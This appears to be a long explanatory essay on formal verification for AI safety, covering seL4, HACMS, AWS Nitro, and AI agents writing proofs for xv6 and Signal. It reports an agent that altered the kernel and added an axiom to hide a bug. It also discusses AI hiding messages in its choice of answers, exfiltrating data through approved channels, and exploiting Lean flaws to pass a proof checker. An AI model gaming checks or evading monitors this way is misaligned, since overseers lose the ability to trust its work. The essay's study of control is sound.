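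Proofs suit chips better than bridges, because manufacturers design circuits to behave as ideal logic despite variations in the underlying physics, so software can usually ignore the physics. The guarantee fails when an attacker uses software to disturb the physics, and Omohundro himself cites programs that flip bits in memory by repeatedly reading nearby cells. Knowing the fundamental laws does not reveal such effects in advance. Someone has to discover each one and add it to the model, or build the chip so that it cannot occur.

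### The database server at the other end

Another commenter, who favours proof-carrying code, raised an objection that does not depend on physics. A proof can show that a program has no buffer overflows, or that it never drives two motors in opposite directions. The commenter imagined trying to prove that the program never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody's server running an old version of MySQL. The proof would need a model of that server, including its bugs, and of every other machine the program might contact. A specification could forbid the program from affecting anything, but then the program would be useless.

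In the buffer example, a program on one machine could send the numbers 4,294,967,288 and 16 to the original buffer program on another. Both are valid 32-bit numbers, and the sender's code runs correctly. Only a specification that included the receiver's faulty check could classify this message as dangerous.

This objection is strongest against proofs that an AI agent will do no harm on the internet. It is weaker against Omohundro's plan to secure infrastructure, because that plan requires proofs about the receiving machine. Once someone has proved the repaired buffer program safe, it is safe whatever any sender does, so nobody has to examine the senders. But this works only for machines that have been replaced, and Omohundro expects a dangerous transition in which older systems remain exposed.

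A filter in front of an old machine can help in simple cases. If it rejects every message in which either number exceeds 64, the sum can't exceed 128, so the arithmetic never wraps round and the faulty check gives the right answer. An engineer could install this filter without knowing about the bug, because no legitimate caller needs larger numbers. Databases are harder to protect this way because they accept requests in a rich language, and the commenter was worried about harmful sequences in which a legitimate user might send any one of the requests. A verified filter would enforce its rules perfectly, but people would still have to write rules that blocked every harmful sequence and let useful work through.

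### Arguments about biology and neural networks

Much of the dispute concerns DNA synthesisers, the machines that build DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro had written that these machines would not operate without a proof of safety, and that design software would produce only what was "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds understood this as a demand to predict what any DNA sequence does in the body, and said meeting it would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson tried to estimate the difficulty by comparison with a 2022 simulation, which covered 20 minutes in the life of a minimal cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion much more complicated cells, and a virus may take years to do harm.

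Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had assumed a biosafety board would approve a list of permitted sequences. He said the machine would only have to refuse everything else, and that they had never proposed that it assess DNA itself. Using a list turns the problem into one of computer security. Comparing a sequence with a list is easy to specify, and a proof could show that the software cannot bypass the comparison, though the machine would also have to resist physical tampering. The board would still have to decide which sequences are safe, and someone might order permitted fragments and join them into something dangerous. The critics' reading was fair given the 2023 wording, but their argument does not count against the narrower proposal.

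Ammann defends an approach between the two. To show that a virus cannot infect people, she would check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This is an overapproximation, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. She says this check is too hard for current science.

Hatfield-Dodds's other technical argument is that neural networks have far too many parameters for verification tools to handle. Verifiers also can't simplify the problem by treating computer arithmetic as exact, because rounding can make the result depend on the order of operations. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to $10^{16}$ and then subtracting $10^{16}$ gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. GPUs may add numbers in a different order on each run, so the same network can give slightly different answers.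 Omohundro replied that intervals can enclose all the possible results. Another commenter answered that the intervals for a large language model would grow too wide to be useful.

Omohundro accepts that verifying large neural networks directly is unlikely to be practical. He instead wants a gatekeeper that checks a proof about each proposed action, so that nobody has to understand the network that proposed it. A network's size also has little bearing on whether engineers can verify the operating system beneath it, because isolating one customer's memory from another's requires control over which addresses each program can use, whatever numbers are stored there. Dickson's doubts about chatbots that provably never mislead people have little bearing on Ammann's proposal. She agrees that natural language is too open for her approach, which she recommends for well-understood domains such as power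 grids and computer hardware.

### Competition from learned systems

Dickson argues that proofs about physical devices would be so valuable commercially that examples should already exist if they were remotely practical. Omohundro argues instead that companies have done without them because testing works fairly well when nobody is attacking a system, and they can patch the software later. Chip makers use formal methods more because chips are more expensive to patch. He expects AI to make attacks more common and proofs cheaper, which would give companies more reason to use proofs.

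Hatfield-Dodds also thinks verified tools would lose out because software with explicit rules will not outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He expects people to keep using learned systems for those tasks, so they will have to manage the risks some other way. He also thinks restricting AI to answering questions is unstable, because a short loop of code can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying that action out. Tegmark hopes to avoid the performance problem by extracting what a network has learned into verified code. Omohundro says nobody has to give up machine learning, because the learned system can find the solution as long as it also supplies a proof.

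Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the AI's answer is correct and is the only correct answer, because an AI that can choose between 1,024 acceptable answers can hide a 10-bit message in its choice. One reader asked her what fraction of economically valuable work would meet this condition. The fraction is unclear, but programming would rarely qualify, since almost any specification has countless correct programs. Ammann also allows a weaker rule that limits how much information the AI's choice of answer can carry.

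The market argument is weak against verified infrastructure itself, because a verified operating system or router competes with an unverified one rather than with a neural network. The two will compete on price, speed and features.

### Which forecasts 2026 has tested

Both sides expected AI to get better at writing proofs. Omohundro reported in 2024 that several experts expected AI to reach the level of a PhD mathematician by 2026, and he believed this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. Dickson accepted that AI would probably help with proofs. The forecast about mathematical ability has held up well, and the AI-written compiler proof described earlier shows that AI can also write proofs about substantial software.

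AI has not yet made it easy to verify real software. Lummis (2026), in *GSAI Seminar March 2026*, cautions that AI's most impressive proofs have been of mathematical theorems, and that the same techniques don't apply directly to software. The speaker at that seminar had tested AI on specifications from a cryptography library in real use, where some functions take a human expert days to verify. Ehrenborg (2026), in *Benchmarks for AI-assisted Formal Verification*, reports that GPT-5-mini reproduced 17 of 65 Lean proofs. This preliminary result came from a small model, so it is a poor guide to what the best systems can do now.

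Dickson's more important forecast was that AI would not greatly help with models and specifications until it was superintelligent, which would be too late. Ammann expected AI assistants to start drafting models and finding gaps in them much sooner. Neither progress in writing proofs nor a verified program with a human-written specification settles this disagreement.

In early 2025 Hatfield-Dodds called the Guaranteed Safe AI programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair, because the main paper was less than a year old and several projects had funding. The advocates have since gained a serious project, Signal Shot, though it covers only software.

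Later sceptical writing is uneven. *The Verification Gap* argues from Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result, that nobody can verify the safety of every general-purpose AI. Like Turing's result, this does not rule out verifying particular systems built together with their proofs. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* raises the more practical worry that an AI may exploit a flaw in Lean to get a bogus proof past Comparator, a tool for checking untrusted proofs. Its two authors have bet $256 on whether this will happen, but they agree that Lean was not originally built to keep out malicious agents.

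A larger bet will test the claim about physical devices. *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* proposed a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against $1,000 from a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper. He wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has published a verified design that allows at least a thousand different keys and made at least three working copies. He also wins if such a lock appears but an expert picks it by the end of 2027. An arbiter will decide whether the proof uses an adequate definition of picking a lock, and one onlooker remarked that finding such a definition is a large part of the difficulty.

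## The case for proving small, critical components

Many researchers who build secure systems accept that nobody can prove everything about a real machine. They want to prove the correctness of a small core that keeps the other parts of the system apart. Those parts would remain unproved but confined, so an attacker who took over one should gain only the permissions it already had.

*seL4* (Heiser, 2026) notes that mainstream operating systems contain tens of millions of lines of code, and that a common rule of thumb is one to three bugs per thousand lines. Even if programmers have improved since that estimate, such a system has thousands of bugs. The worst are in the kernel, the part of the operating system that has full control of the processor, because every other program depends on it for protection. A microkernel shrinks this part to the few mechanisms that isolate programs and let them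 communicate. Drivers, file systems and network software run outside it as ordinary programs.

Proofs also cost less for small cores. According to Heiser, the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. A specification of size *n* therefore costs about $n^2$ units of work, while *k* separate modules of size *n*/*k* cost

$k\,(n/k)^2 = n^2/k$.

Real modules save less than this, because splitting a system usually makes its total specification longer.

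In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) made an early case for this approach in AI safety. They proposed running AI on "verified substrates" and combining guarantees about components into guarantees about whole systems. They also warned that this would not remove every security flaw, because the assumptions behind a proof can be wrong.

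### How isolation limits an attack

Suppose the faulty buffer program runs as one component on a verified microkernel, and an attacker makes it write far outside the buffer. The processor checks every write against a table of the memory that the component may use, which only the kernel can change. If the address is not in the table, the processor stops the write and hands control to the kernel. If the address is in the table, the attacker overwrites some of the component's own memory and may take over the component, but the kernel still controls what the component can access.

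The microkernel seL4 makes these decisions with *capabilities*, unforgeable tokens that each give a component a particular right over a particular object, such as the right to write to one page of memory. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes two theorems about capabilities. Let *p* be a policy that lists what each component may do to the others, and let the kernel move from state *s* to state *s′* when it handles a request.

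- Authority confinement: if the permissions in *s* are within *p*, so are the permissions in *s′*.
- Integrity: if the permissions in *s* are within *p*, the running component changes only what *p* allows it to change.

If the system starts within the policy, authority confinement keeps it there after every request, so integrity applies to each one. Neither theorem depends on the code inside the component, so both apply equally to a correct program, a virus and an AI agent. This is the main attraction for AI safety, because engineers can confine a neural network without verifying it.

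The theorems require a sensible policy. For instance, an untrusted component must not be allowed to pass its permissions to components outside its own group. Trusted components may have wider rights, but someone must verify separately that they do not misuse those rights.

Confinement does not prevent harm that the policy permits. If a component is allowed to edit a customer database, an attacker who controls that component can fill the database with false records. The attacker can also send misleading requests to a trusted component, which may act on them. Anjana Rajan argues in a keynote abstract for seL4's 2026 summit that whole systems can be unpredictable even when each component behaves exactly as proved.

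### From specification to machine code

The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof connects four descriptions of it:

1. The *abstract specification* describes the effect of each request to the kernel without explaining how the kernel achieves it.
2. The *executable specification* adds the data structures and algorithms. The team wrote a prototype in the programming language Haskell and translated it automatically into the proof assistant Isabelle.
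3. The C code is a fast version that programmers wrote by hand.
4. The binary is the machine code that the computer loads.

Each description refines the one above it, so the binary behaves only in ways that the abstract specification allows. People wrote the first two refinement proofs in Isabelle. An automatic tool proved that the binary refines the C code, using SMT solvers and a second proof assistant. People therefore no longer have to trust the C compiler, but they do have to trust that tool.

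Klein and colleagues spent most of their effort on invariants, proving more than 150. Some concern memory reuse. Before the kernel reuses a region of memory, it must confirm that nothing still refers to an object there. Searching the whole system would be slow, so the kernel keeps a family tree of capabilities and checks only whether the region's capability has any descendants. Two invariants make this check sufficient. Every object in use has a capability somewhere, and any capability for an object in the region must descend from the region's own capability. So if the region's capability has no descendants, the region contains no objects in use.

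The proofs revealed many errors that ordinary use had missed. Before verification of the C code began in earnest, student projects and work on a version for Intel processors had uncovered 16 defects in it. Verification uncovered another 144. Most were simple mistakes such as typing errors, but many of the errors found in the project could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

A kernel could correctly implement a bad specification, so the team went on to prove integrity and confidentiality. The integrity work took only 7.4 person-months because the team could prove integrity for the abstract specification, and refinement extended the result to the code.

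Proving confidentiality, a form of non-interference, took 40.7 person-months. The original kernel did not have this property, because its choice of which program to run next could reveal what other programs were doing. The team made the kernel run programs on a fixed schedule instead. They also had to remove choices that the abstract specification had left open, since a refinement could resolve such a choice in a way that leaks a secret.

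### What the seL4 proofs cost

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. The project's own figures match, but also show what the total includes.

| Work on seL4, from Klein and colleagues | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Reusable proof tools and frameworks | 9 |
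| The two specifications in Isabelle | 0.5 |
| Proof from abstract to executable specification | 8 |
| Proof from executable specification to C | 3 |
| Proof of a faster route for messages | 0.4 |
| Integrity | 0.6 |
| Confidentiality | 3.4 |
| Proof from C to binary | 2 |
| Model for describing a system's set-up, with its proof | 2 |

The tools, specifications and first two refinement proofs took a total of 20.5 person-years. Heiser gives 11 because he leaves out the reusable tools. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives about 25 because it also counts design and programming. With the later proofs, verification took about 29 person-years. The proofs have since grown to more than a million lines.

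Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar team could verify a new kernel in about six person-years by reusing the tools. Verifying a mainstream operating system this way would still take far too much work. At 11 person-years for 8,500 lines of C, ten million lines would take about 13,000 person-years if effort grew in proportion to the number of lines, and about 15 million person-years if it grew with the square of that number.

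Later changes can also take a lot of work to verify. Small optimisations usually took two or three days, but one new kind of capability took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. Although it changed less than 5% of the code, it broke assumptions that proofs throughout the kernel relied on.

Verified seL4 was nearly as fast as a comparable unverified kernel. In Klein and colleagues' tests, passing a message between two components took 227 processor cycles on seL4 and 206 on the unverified kernel.

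### What the seL4 proofs assume

The original proofs assume that the hardware, the boot code, some hand-written assembly and the processor's cache-management operations are correct. The integrity and confidentiality proofs also assume that devices cannot write directly to memory. The confidentiality proof does not cover leaks through timing.

seL4's record fits these limits. The project reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since it completed the proof in 2009, despite continual testing and more than a decade of deployment. It has found defects in every kind of code that the proofs don't cover. For example, the release notes for seL4 version 16.0.0 describe a flaw that could crash the kernel on older Arm processors if a program used an out-of-date permission for a page of memory. The flaw also affected verified versions because it was in the cache operations, which the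 proof assumes are correct.

*seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announces that the verification company Proofcraft has finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors. But Heiser says the proofs apply to only one processor core, and the project's list of *Verified Configurations* excludes the hardware that controls which memory a device can reach. These limits matter on an AI server, which has many cores and accelerators that normally read and write memory directly. The existing proofs therefore cannot show that seL4 would isolate programs on such a server.

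These limits matter less in smaller machines. Heiser reports that seL4 runs in military systems and in electric cars that the Chinese company NIO has sold since 2024. He admits it is hard to use because it has no file system, network software or drivers. His group's LionsOS supplies these as small, separate components. LionsOS can also run an unmodified Linux driver inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer, so engineers can keep old code without trusting it.

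### CompCert

A compiler is another good candidate for proof, because one verified compiler can serve many programs. CompCert's theorem took about three person-years to prove, and it covers every C program that compiles successfully and avoids undefined behaviour. The seL4 team spent about two person-years proving that one kernel's binary matches its source code, but this let them keep using an ordinary compiler.

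Independent tests support CompCert's correctness proof. The seL4 project quotes researchers who used about six years of processor time to compile random programs with CompCert. They found none of the middle-stage errors they had found in every other compiler they tested. However, people have found bugs in parts of CompCert that the proof doesn't cover.

### The helicopter trial

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested verified software on vehicles against professional attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which started in 2012. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the attackers, known as the red team, had six weeks with each vehicle, all its documents and its source code. The programme assumed that the hardware was correct, and it concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker can use them against many vehicles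 at once.

In the first round, the red team found serious flaws in every vehicle. They cut a small quadcopter off from its operator in flight and flew it themselves. Engineers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software and proved that it could not misuse memory, would ignore any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and would eventually act on every valid message that reached it. The red team spent another six weeks on the new version and could not break in.

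It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the proofs. The original quadcopter had no security, so requiring credentials would have stopped the first attack even without a proof.

The trial on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots, is better evidence for confinement. The red team again had six weeks and more access than a real attacker could expect. Kathleen Fisher, the programme's founding manager, says in an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation that the team could not "break out and disrupt the operation".

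Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) reports that the helicopter was also attacked in flight, through hostile camera software and a virus on a USB stick that someone had plugged in during maintenance. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight. Isolation should produce this result, because it stops attackers who control some components from using them to reach the rest. Nextgov's *How Do You Protect a Helicopter From a Hacker?* (2017) gives a different account of a practice run, in which the red team infected the helicopter from a mechanic's USB stick and another team then loaded the HACMS software to regain control. That run may have started with unprotected software.

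Some people on the project overstated its results. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) quotes Darren Cofer, an engineer on the project, as saying that the team had proved its systems free of exploitable vulnerabilities. But the proofs covered only specified properties of the software and assumed that the hardware was correct. The attackers were people with a few weeks to work, so their failure is weak evidence about what vulnerabilities a much more capable AI could find outside the proofs.

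### A verified isolation layer in the cloud

Cloud companies rent parts of one server to different customers and give each a virtual machine. A *hypervisor* keeps these machines apart, so a flaw in it could expose every customer on the server. Klein and colleagues mention an early attempt to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V hypervisor. The researchers abandoned that attempt and turned to a small, idealised hypervisor.

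Amazon Web Services (AWS) instead wrote a new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, designed for verification from the start. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) describes it as a small layer beneath the company's existing hypervisor. The engine controls the tables that translate each virtual machine's addresses into real memory. The existing hypervisor still decides when each virtual machine runs and when to move it to another server, but it needs the engine for anything that touches a customer's memory, processor registers or devices. An attacker who took over the existing hypervisor should therefore be unable to read a customer's data. The attacker might still be able to stop the customer's virtual machine from running, because AWS does not list availability among the properties it has proved.

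The engine became generally available in June 2026 on servers with AWS's Graviton5 processor. InfoQ (2026) reports that it is the first formally verified hypervisor isolation in a major public cloud. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, lists the proved properties:

- No unauthorised party can read or change a virtual machine's private data.
- Each verified request to the engine has the effect that its specification describes.
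- The code never fails with a runtime error.
- The code never misuses memory.

The proofs do not yet cover the whole engine. Mulligan wrote in December 2025 that AWS had proved that all operations behave correctly, but Saidi's later account limits the verification to the requests that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. The narrower claim is safer to rely on. AWS also assumes that the hardware and the compiler for Rust, the engine's programming language, are correct. It plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs, but until they do, customers have to rely on the company's own account of what it has proved.

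The proof is large for such a small component. Mulligan reported about 260,000 lines of models and proofs, and The Mainstream's *AWS launches Graviton5 with 192 cores and formally verified VM isolation technology* later reported more than 330,000. But the project shows that a company can put a verified core under an existing system without replacing the whole system, and that at least one company considers this worth the effort. Graviton5 is a general-purpose processor, so AI agents can run their programs on these servers, but the published proofs do not cover the accelerators that run large models.

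### Confining AI agents

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach to AI. It calls for mechanisms that provably prevent specific dangerous actions by an AI, such as sending out data without authorisation, rather than a proof that the AI is safe in general. The agenda draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked possible areas of work. Formal verification came ninth in importance. Rules for what AI agents may do came third, and using secure hardware to protect model weights and other sensitive data while in use came fourth.

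These priorities fit together as seL4's policy and kernel do. Suppose a company lets an AI agent read one project's files and send messages only to a gateway, which forwards them only to approved addresses. The model's weights are in a separate component that the agent cannot reach. A verified core could guarantee that every message passes through the gateway, even if the agent takes full control of its own component. The company would also need to prove that the gateway forwards messages only to the approved addresses.

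The agent could still hide stolen data in a message to an approved address. The protection also weakens as people give agents more to do. An agent that is allowed to change a company's software can plant a flaw in it without breaking any rule, and the isolation proof would remain valid.

The ranking shows what these experts consider important but is not evidence that the work is feasible. Formal verification was not among their six most cost-effective priorities. One co-author helped found a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents and could profit if people follow the advice. Gekker and colleagues disclose this conflict, and independent reviewers checked the paper with it in mind.

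### Where the three views part

The three groups agree that a proof about software can be valid and useful. They disagree about how much software beyond a small core is worth verifying.

| Point in dispute | Advocates of provably safe infrastructure | Critics | Supporters of small verified cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | AI will make proofs cheap enough for every program on a powerful machine | AI will help with proofs, but not soon enough with models and specifications | Proofs are worth their cost for small parts that many systems share |
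| Hardware models | Known physics can supply models that cover chips, sensors and tampering | No proof can show that a particular machine matches its model | Assume the hardware is correct, and protect it by other means |
| Networks | Verified devices can enforce rules and monitor one another | A safe program can still trigger unknown bugs in other people's machines | Verify that a machine rejects bad messages, without promising that good ones arrive |
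| Specifications | People can state the important requirements precisely, with help from AI | The most important requirements are too vague or complex to state | Choose narrow requirements, such as isolation, that suit many uses |
| Replacing what exists | Everyone who supplies sufficiently powerful hardware must adopt the new devices | Companies will keep using unverified systems that work better or cost less | Put a verified core beneath old software and confine it |
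| Benefit to safety | People could keep control of AI that is smarter than they are | Proofs would leave the main dangers in place and could create false confidence | A break-in would do less damage, but the AI itself could still misuse its permissions |

If proofs took less work, the advocates and the supporters of small cores would disagree less, because engineers could extend a verified core to drivers, gateways and eventually whole operating systems. This would do much less to answer the critics, whose main objections are about specifications and whether a model matches the physical machine.

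## The cost of software proofs since AI began writing them

At the rate of the seL4 project, verifying an operating system of ten million lines would take thousands of person-years. In 2026, AI agents wrote proofs in weeks or months that would have taken teams of experts years. Proofs about small systems now take much less work. The same will be true of large systems only if the work does not grow much faster than the code, if people can do a small enough share of it, and if the proofs can be updated as fast as programmers change the code.

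### A proof of the whole xv6 kernel

The most detailed evidence comes from Kaashoek and Zeldovich, who verified the kernel of xv6, an operating system not designed with verification in mind. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 RISC-V instructions. It follows the traditional Unix design, so unlike a microkernel, it includes the file system and device drivers. It runs on eight cores, accepts interrupts while its own code is running, and lets the disk write directly to memory. The seL4 proofs cover only one core and mostly avoid interrupts during kernel code and direct memory writes by devices.

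The main theorem about the kernel starts with a computer that is switched off. It assumes that memory contains the exact bytes of the compiled kernel at every boot, and that the disk contains a known set of files at the first boot. Under these assumptions, the kernel's invariants hold at every moment, regardless of the order in which cores and devices act and interrupts and power failures occur. It follows that no user program can corrupt the kernel's memory, the file system stays consistent after a power failure, and the kernel never performs a hardware operation whose result is undefined.

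A second theorem builds on the first and restricts what can appear on the screen. It covers seven small programs and the ways a user can combine them. For example, if a user saves the word "again" in a file, restarts the machine and searches the file for lines containing the letter "a", the machine may print only "again" or one of the permitted errors. If the user overwrites the program that reads commands, the theorem no longer restricts the output, but the kernel's invariants still hold.

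The theorem also allows for unverified programs, and such a system would have to treat software from an AI agent as unverified. The user can run an unverified program in a sandbox that stops it from opening files or ending other processes. The program can still write to the screen, so it could imitate the real system by printing a fake prompt. Once such a program has run, the theorem therefore does not cover what the screen shows until the next restart.

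The proof uses *concurrent separation logic*. Each part of the proof owns pieces of the machine's state, and the code it describes may change only those pieces. When a core acquires a lock, it also takes ownership of the data the lock protects. Engineers can reason about one core at a time, because no other core can change that data until the first one releases the lock.

This method exposed an error in the function that clears away a finished process. The function changed the record of the process's parent while holding the wrong lock. The proof had no ownership of that record at the time, so it could not justify the change. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found ten bugs in the kernel and one in the text-search program grep. One kernel bug let a file's link count overflow and become negative, after which deleting a link crashed the kernel. The overflow was the same kind of wrap-around that broke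 the buffer program.

Another bug shows that a proof can catch errors that years of testing miss. Processors keep recently used instructions in a small, fast memory called a cache. After xv6 loaded a new program, the cache could still contain instructions from an earlier one, and the processor might run those instead. Programmers had tested xv6 on an emulator called QEMU, which does not reproduce this behaviour, so no amount of testing there would have revealed the bug. The formal description of RISC-V allows the behaviour, and it occurred on a real RISC-V board.

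### What the people did and what the agents did

The finished proof has 1,597,440 lines of Rocq. Tools generated 331,166 of these, for example by translating the kernel's bytes into Rocq, and agents running in Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the rest. The work took 102 days from the first idea to the completed proof, including the time to build the logical framework. If both researchers had worked on nothing else, they would have spent just under seven person-months.

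They spent much of that time directing the agents. They wrote 6,058 prompts, or nearly one for each line of the kernel. Most were short requests for routine work, such as finishing the proof of a named function, and the median length was 13 words. They used the longer prompts to settle design questions.

The agents were good at proving functions once they had clear specifications, but they struggled to invent the concepts that keep specifications short. They first described the file system entirely in terms of raw bytes on the disk, and the specifications became so long and fragile that the agents could not finish. They completed the proofs after Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them introduce files and directories as mathematical objects. People also had to work out which lock should own which data.

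An agent with an unclear goal could spend days adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof. In three parts of the project, the researchers needed three attempts before they understood the problem well enough to state it properly. In some of these failures, the agent tried to avoid the problem instead of solving it. One agent could not prove a function correct because of a bug it had not noticed, so it changed the kernel and added an axiom that hid the bug. The project's automatic checks list every axiom behind the main theorem, so people can catch an axiom added this way.

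They caught another problem only by luck. Near the end, they asked an agent to archive the notes on finished work, and it replied that one part was unfinished. The theorem about surviving crashes assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it didn't cover real crashes. Rocq had correctly accepted the proof because the theorem was true as stated. The agents had recorded this limitation in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full.

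Agents could sometimes supply the criticism themselves. One agent spent about two days redesigning a difficult proof without success. The researchers then gave its plans to two other agents, which found faults in them over about ten rounds of review. The first agent then finished the proof in two hours. This suggests people may eventually have less to do, though the researchers still had to notice that the agent was stuck and organise the review.

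### What the agents' work cost

Kaashoek and Zeldovich paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, plus the rent of several cloud machines. The computing may have cost much more than they paid. The agents produced 235 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), or about 35,000 for each line of the kernel. They also read 174 billion tokens, nearly all of them repeats that the provider had cached. At an assumed price of ten cents per million, the cached tokens alone would have cost about $17,000.

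Even a computing bill several times higher would be small compared with the salaries for 20 person-years of work. Computing is therefore no longer the main obstacle for a system of this size. People who can recognise a bad specification and propose a better abstraction are scarcer. Both researchers had worked on verified systems for years, so we can't tell from their result how ordinary programmers would do with the same agents.

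### What the xv6 theorem leaves out

The theorem includes no liveness property, so it would still hold if the kernel stopped responding. The kernel can also halt by design when it runs out of certain resources, so an attacker might be able to stop the machine without violating the theorem.

The lack of a non-interference proof is more serious for an AI server that several customers share. Adding one may also take a lot of work, since proving confidentiality for seL4 took more than five times as much effort as proving integrity. A similar proof for xv6 would have to deal with eight cores that share memory, so the 102 days probably do not include the hardest security property to prove.

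The proof also depends on a particular model of shared memory. Processors often delay or reorder reads and writes to save time, so two cores may see events in different orders. The xv6 model lets a core delay its writes and reorder its reads, but all writes still enter memory in a single order. The standard RISC-V rules allow more reordering, so a chip that follows them could run the kernel in ways the proof does not cover. RISC-V also defines stricter rules that chip makers can adopt.

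Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested their model against QEMU, a physical board and a simulated processor. Their 77 tests revealed 35 discrepancies. Some were harmless, but others required changes to the proof. For example, the model originally assumed that the disk handled requests in the order it received them, but QEMU sometimes reordered them. The researchers had to change the model and redo the disk driver proofs. The file system didn't have this problem because its specification already allowed for reordered writes.

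### AlphaProof Code and Signal

A month after the xv6 paper's latest revision, Google DeepMind announced that a system of AI agents called AlphaProof Code had verified the main cryptographic protections in Signal, which is already widely used, down to machine instructions. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes the work, which took four weeks. The agents examined a program compiled for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm instruction set that most phones use.

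EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes the program as a small command-line tool linked with libsignal, the library that implements Signal's protocol. The tool, which is separate from the Signal app, sets up a conversation between two people and exchanges messages. The proofs cover those operations but not key generation, so an attacker who could predict the keys could read the messages even if every theorem were true.

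According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the agents began by defining in Lean what Arm instructions, memory and Linux system calls do. People and agents then wrote the specifications for Signal's cryptography. About 1.2 million lines of Lean cover the reasoning about the protocol, and another 5.3 million show that the binary does what this reasoning requires. (The summary of Kohli and Chaudhuri's announcement says only "over three million lines".) To accept the conclusion, people have to trust about 26,000 lines, which contain the security specifications and the description of the Arm machine.

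The protocol starts with a handshake called PQXDH, which lets two people agree on a secret key even if one is offline. The Triple Ratchet then keeps replacing the keys, so someone who steals one can't read earlier messages, or later ones after losing access to the device. The proofs show that messages stay secret and authentic, and that the protocol recovers from key theft in this way.

DeepMind modelled the attacker in two ways. In a *computational* proof, the attacker has limited computing power, and the result depends on the unproved assumptions about cryptography described earlier. DeepMind's computational proofs cover the handshake and the ratchet, but only against ordinary computers. A *symbolic* proof is simpler because it assumes that nobody can break the encryption without the key. DeepMind used this approach to show that the secret from the handshake would remain safe from a future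 quantum computer. This does not show that Signal as a whole is safe from quantum computers, because the two people still confirm each other's identities by a method that depends on classical cryptography, according to Libnanews' *Signal*.

Libnanews also reports that the proofs use contracts for low-level cryptographic components, which specify what each component should do without proving that its code does so. Signal Shot is verifying such functions, including the elliptic-curve arithmetic described earlier. The two projects could therefore complement each other, but someone would have to show that Signal Shot's specifications match DeepMind's contracts and that the compiler preserved the Rust code's behaviour.

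The team checked its specifications by putting two previously fixed bugs back into test versions of the program. In both cases, the agents proved that the faulty version violated a security theorem. This is useful evidence, because a specification that was too weak would have let the bugs through. But two known bugs are a small sample, and catching them is little evidence that the specifications would catch kinds of mistakes nobody has thought of.

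UA.News' *Google DeepMind verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays an Ars Technica report, says that the researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they verified, and that earlier proofs by the Signal Foundation made the analysis faster. The four weeks therefore do not show how long AI would need for a protocol that experts had never formalised. DeepMind has not disclosed the computing cost, and acknowledges that the method needs further development before it can be applied to large programs.

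The project also gives some evidence that AI began to help with models and specifications earlier than Dickson expected, at least with digital systems whose behaviour people have already documented. Dickson forecast that AI would not help much with this work until it was superintelligent. The project's agents drafted a model of the Arm machine, and ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) says that people worked with AI models to turn Signal's security goals into specifications. But human experts reviewed every specification. Tom's Hardware quotes the researchers as saying that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and they spent most of their effort on specifications.

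The agents also marked about 1% of the codebase for human review. If this means 1% of the Lean text, that is about 65,000 lines, which would be a lot for a small team to read carefully in four weeks.

### Specifications and tools for other software

Writing a specification from scratch takes an expert's time, but many programmers have already written something close to one in the form of a *fuzz test*, which runs a function on many random inputs and reports any crash or broken rule. An engineer can convert such a test into a specification for a proof.

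A fuzz test of the buffer program would choose random values of `off` and `len`, run the program and report any write outside the buffer. To turn the test into a specification, an engineer replaces the random values with the claim that the program never writes outside the buffer for any `off` and `len`. Random values would rarely trigger the bug in the original program, but an attempt to prove the claim would fail at the faulty check, whichever inputs triggered the bug.

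This approach could cover many libraries quickly because the programmers have already decided what to check. However, many fuzz tests check only that a program doesn't crash or misuse memory, so a function that returns the wrong answer would pass.

Published standards are another source of specifications. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes Microsoft's work to verify parts of SymCrypt, its cryptography library. People turn the standard for an algorithm into a formal specification, Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean, and engineers and AI agents prove that the translated code matches the specification. The standard solves much of the specification problem, because experts have already described the algorithm precisely and others have checked the description. Few other parts of a computer system have a comparable description.

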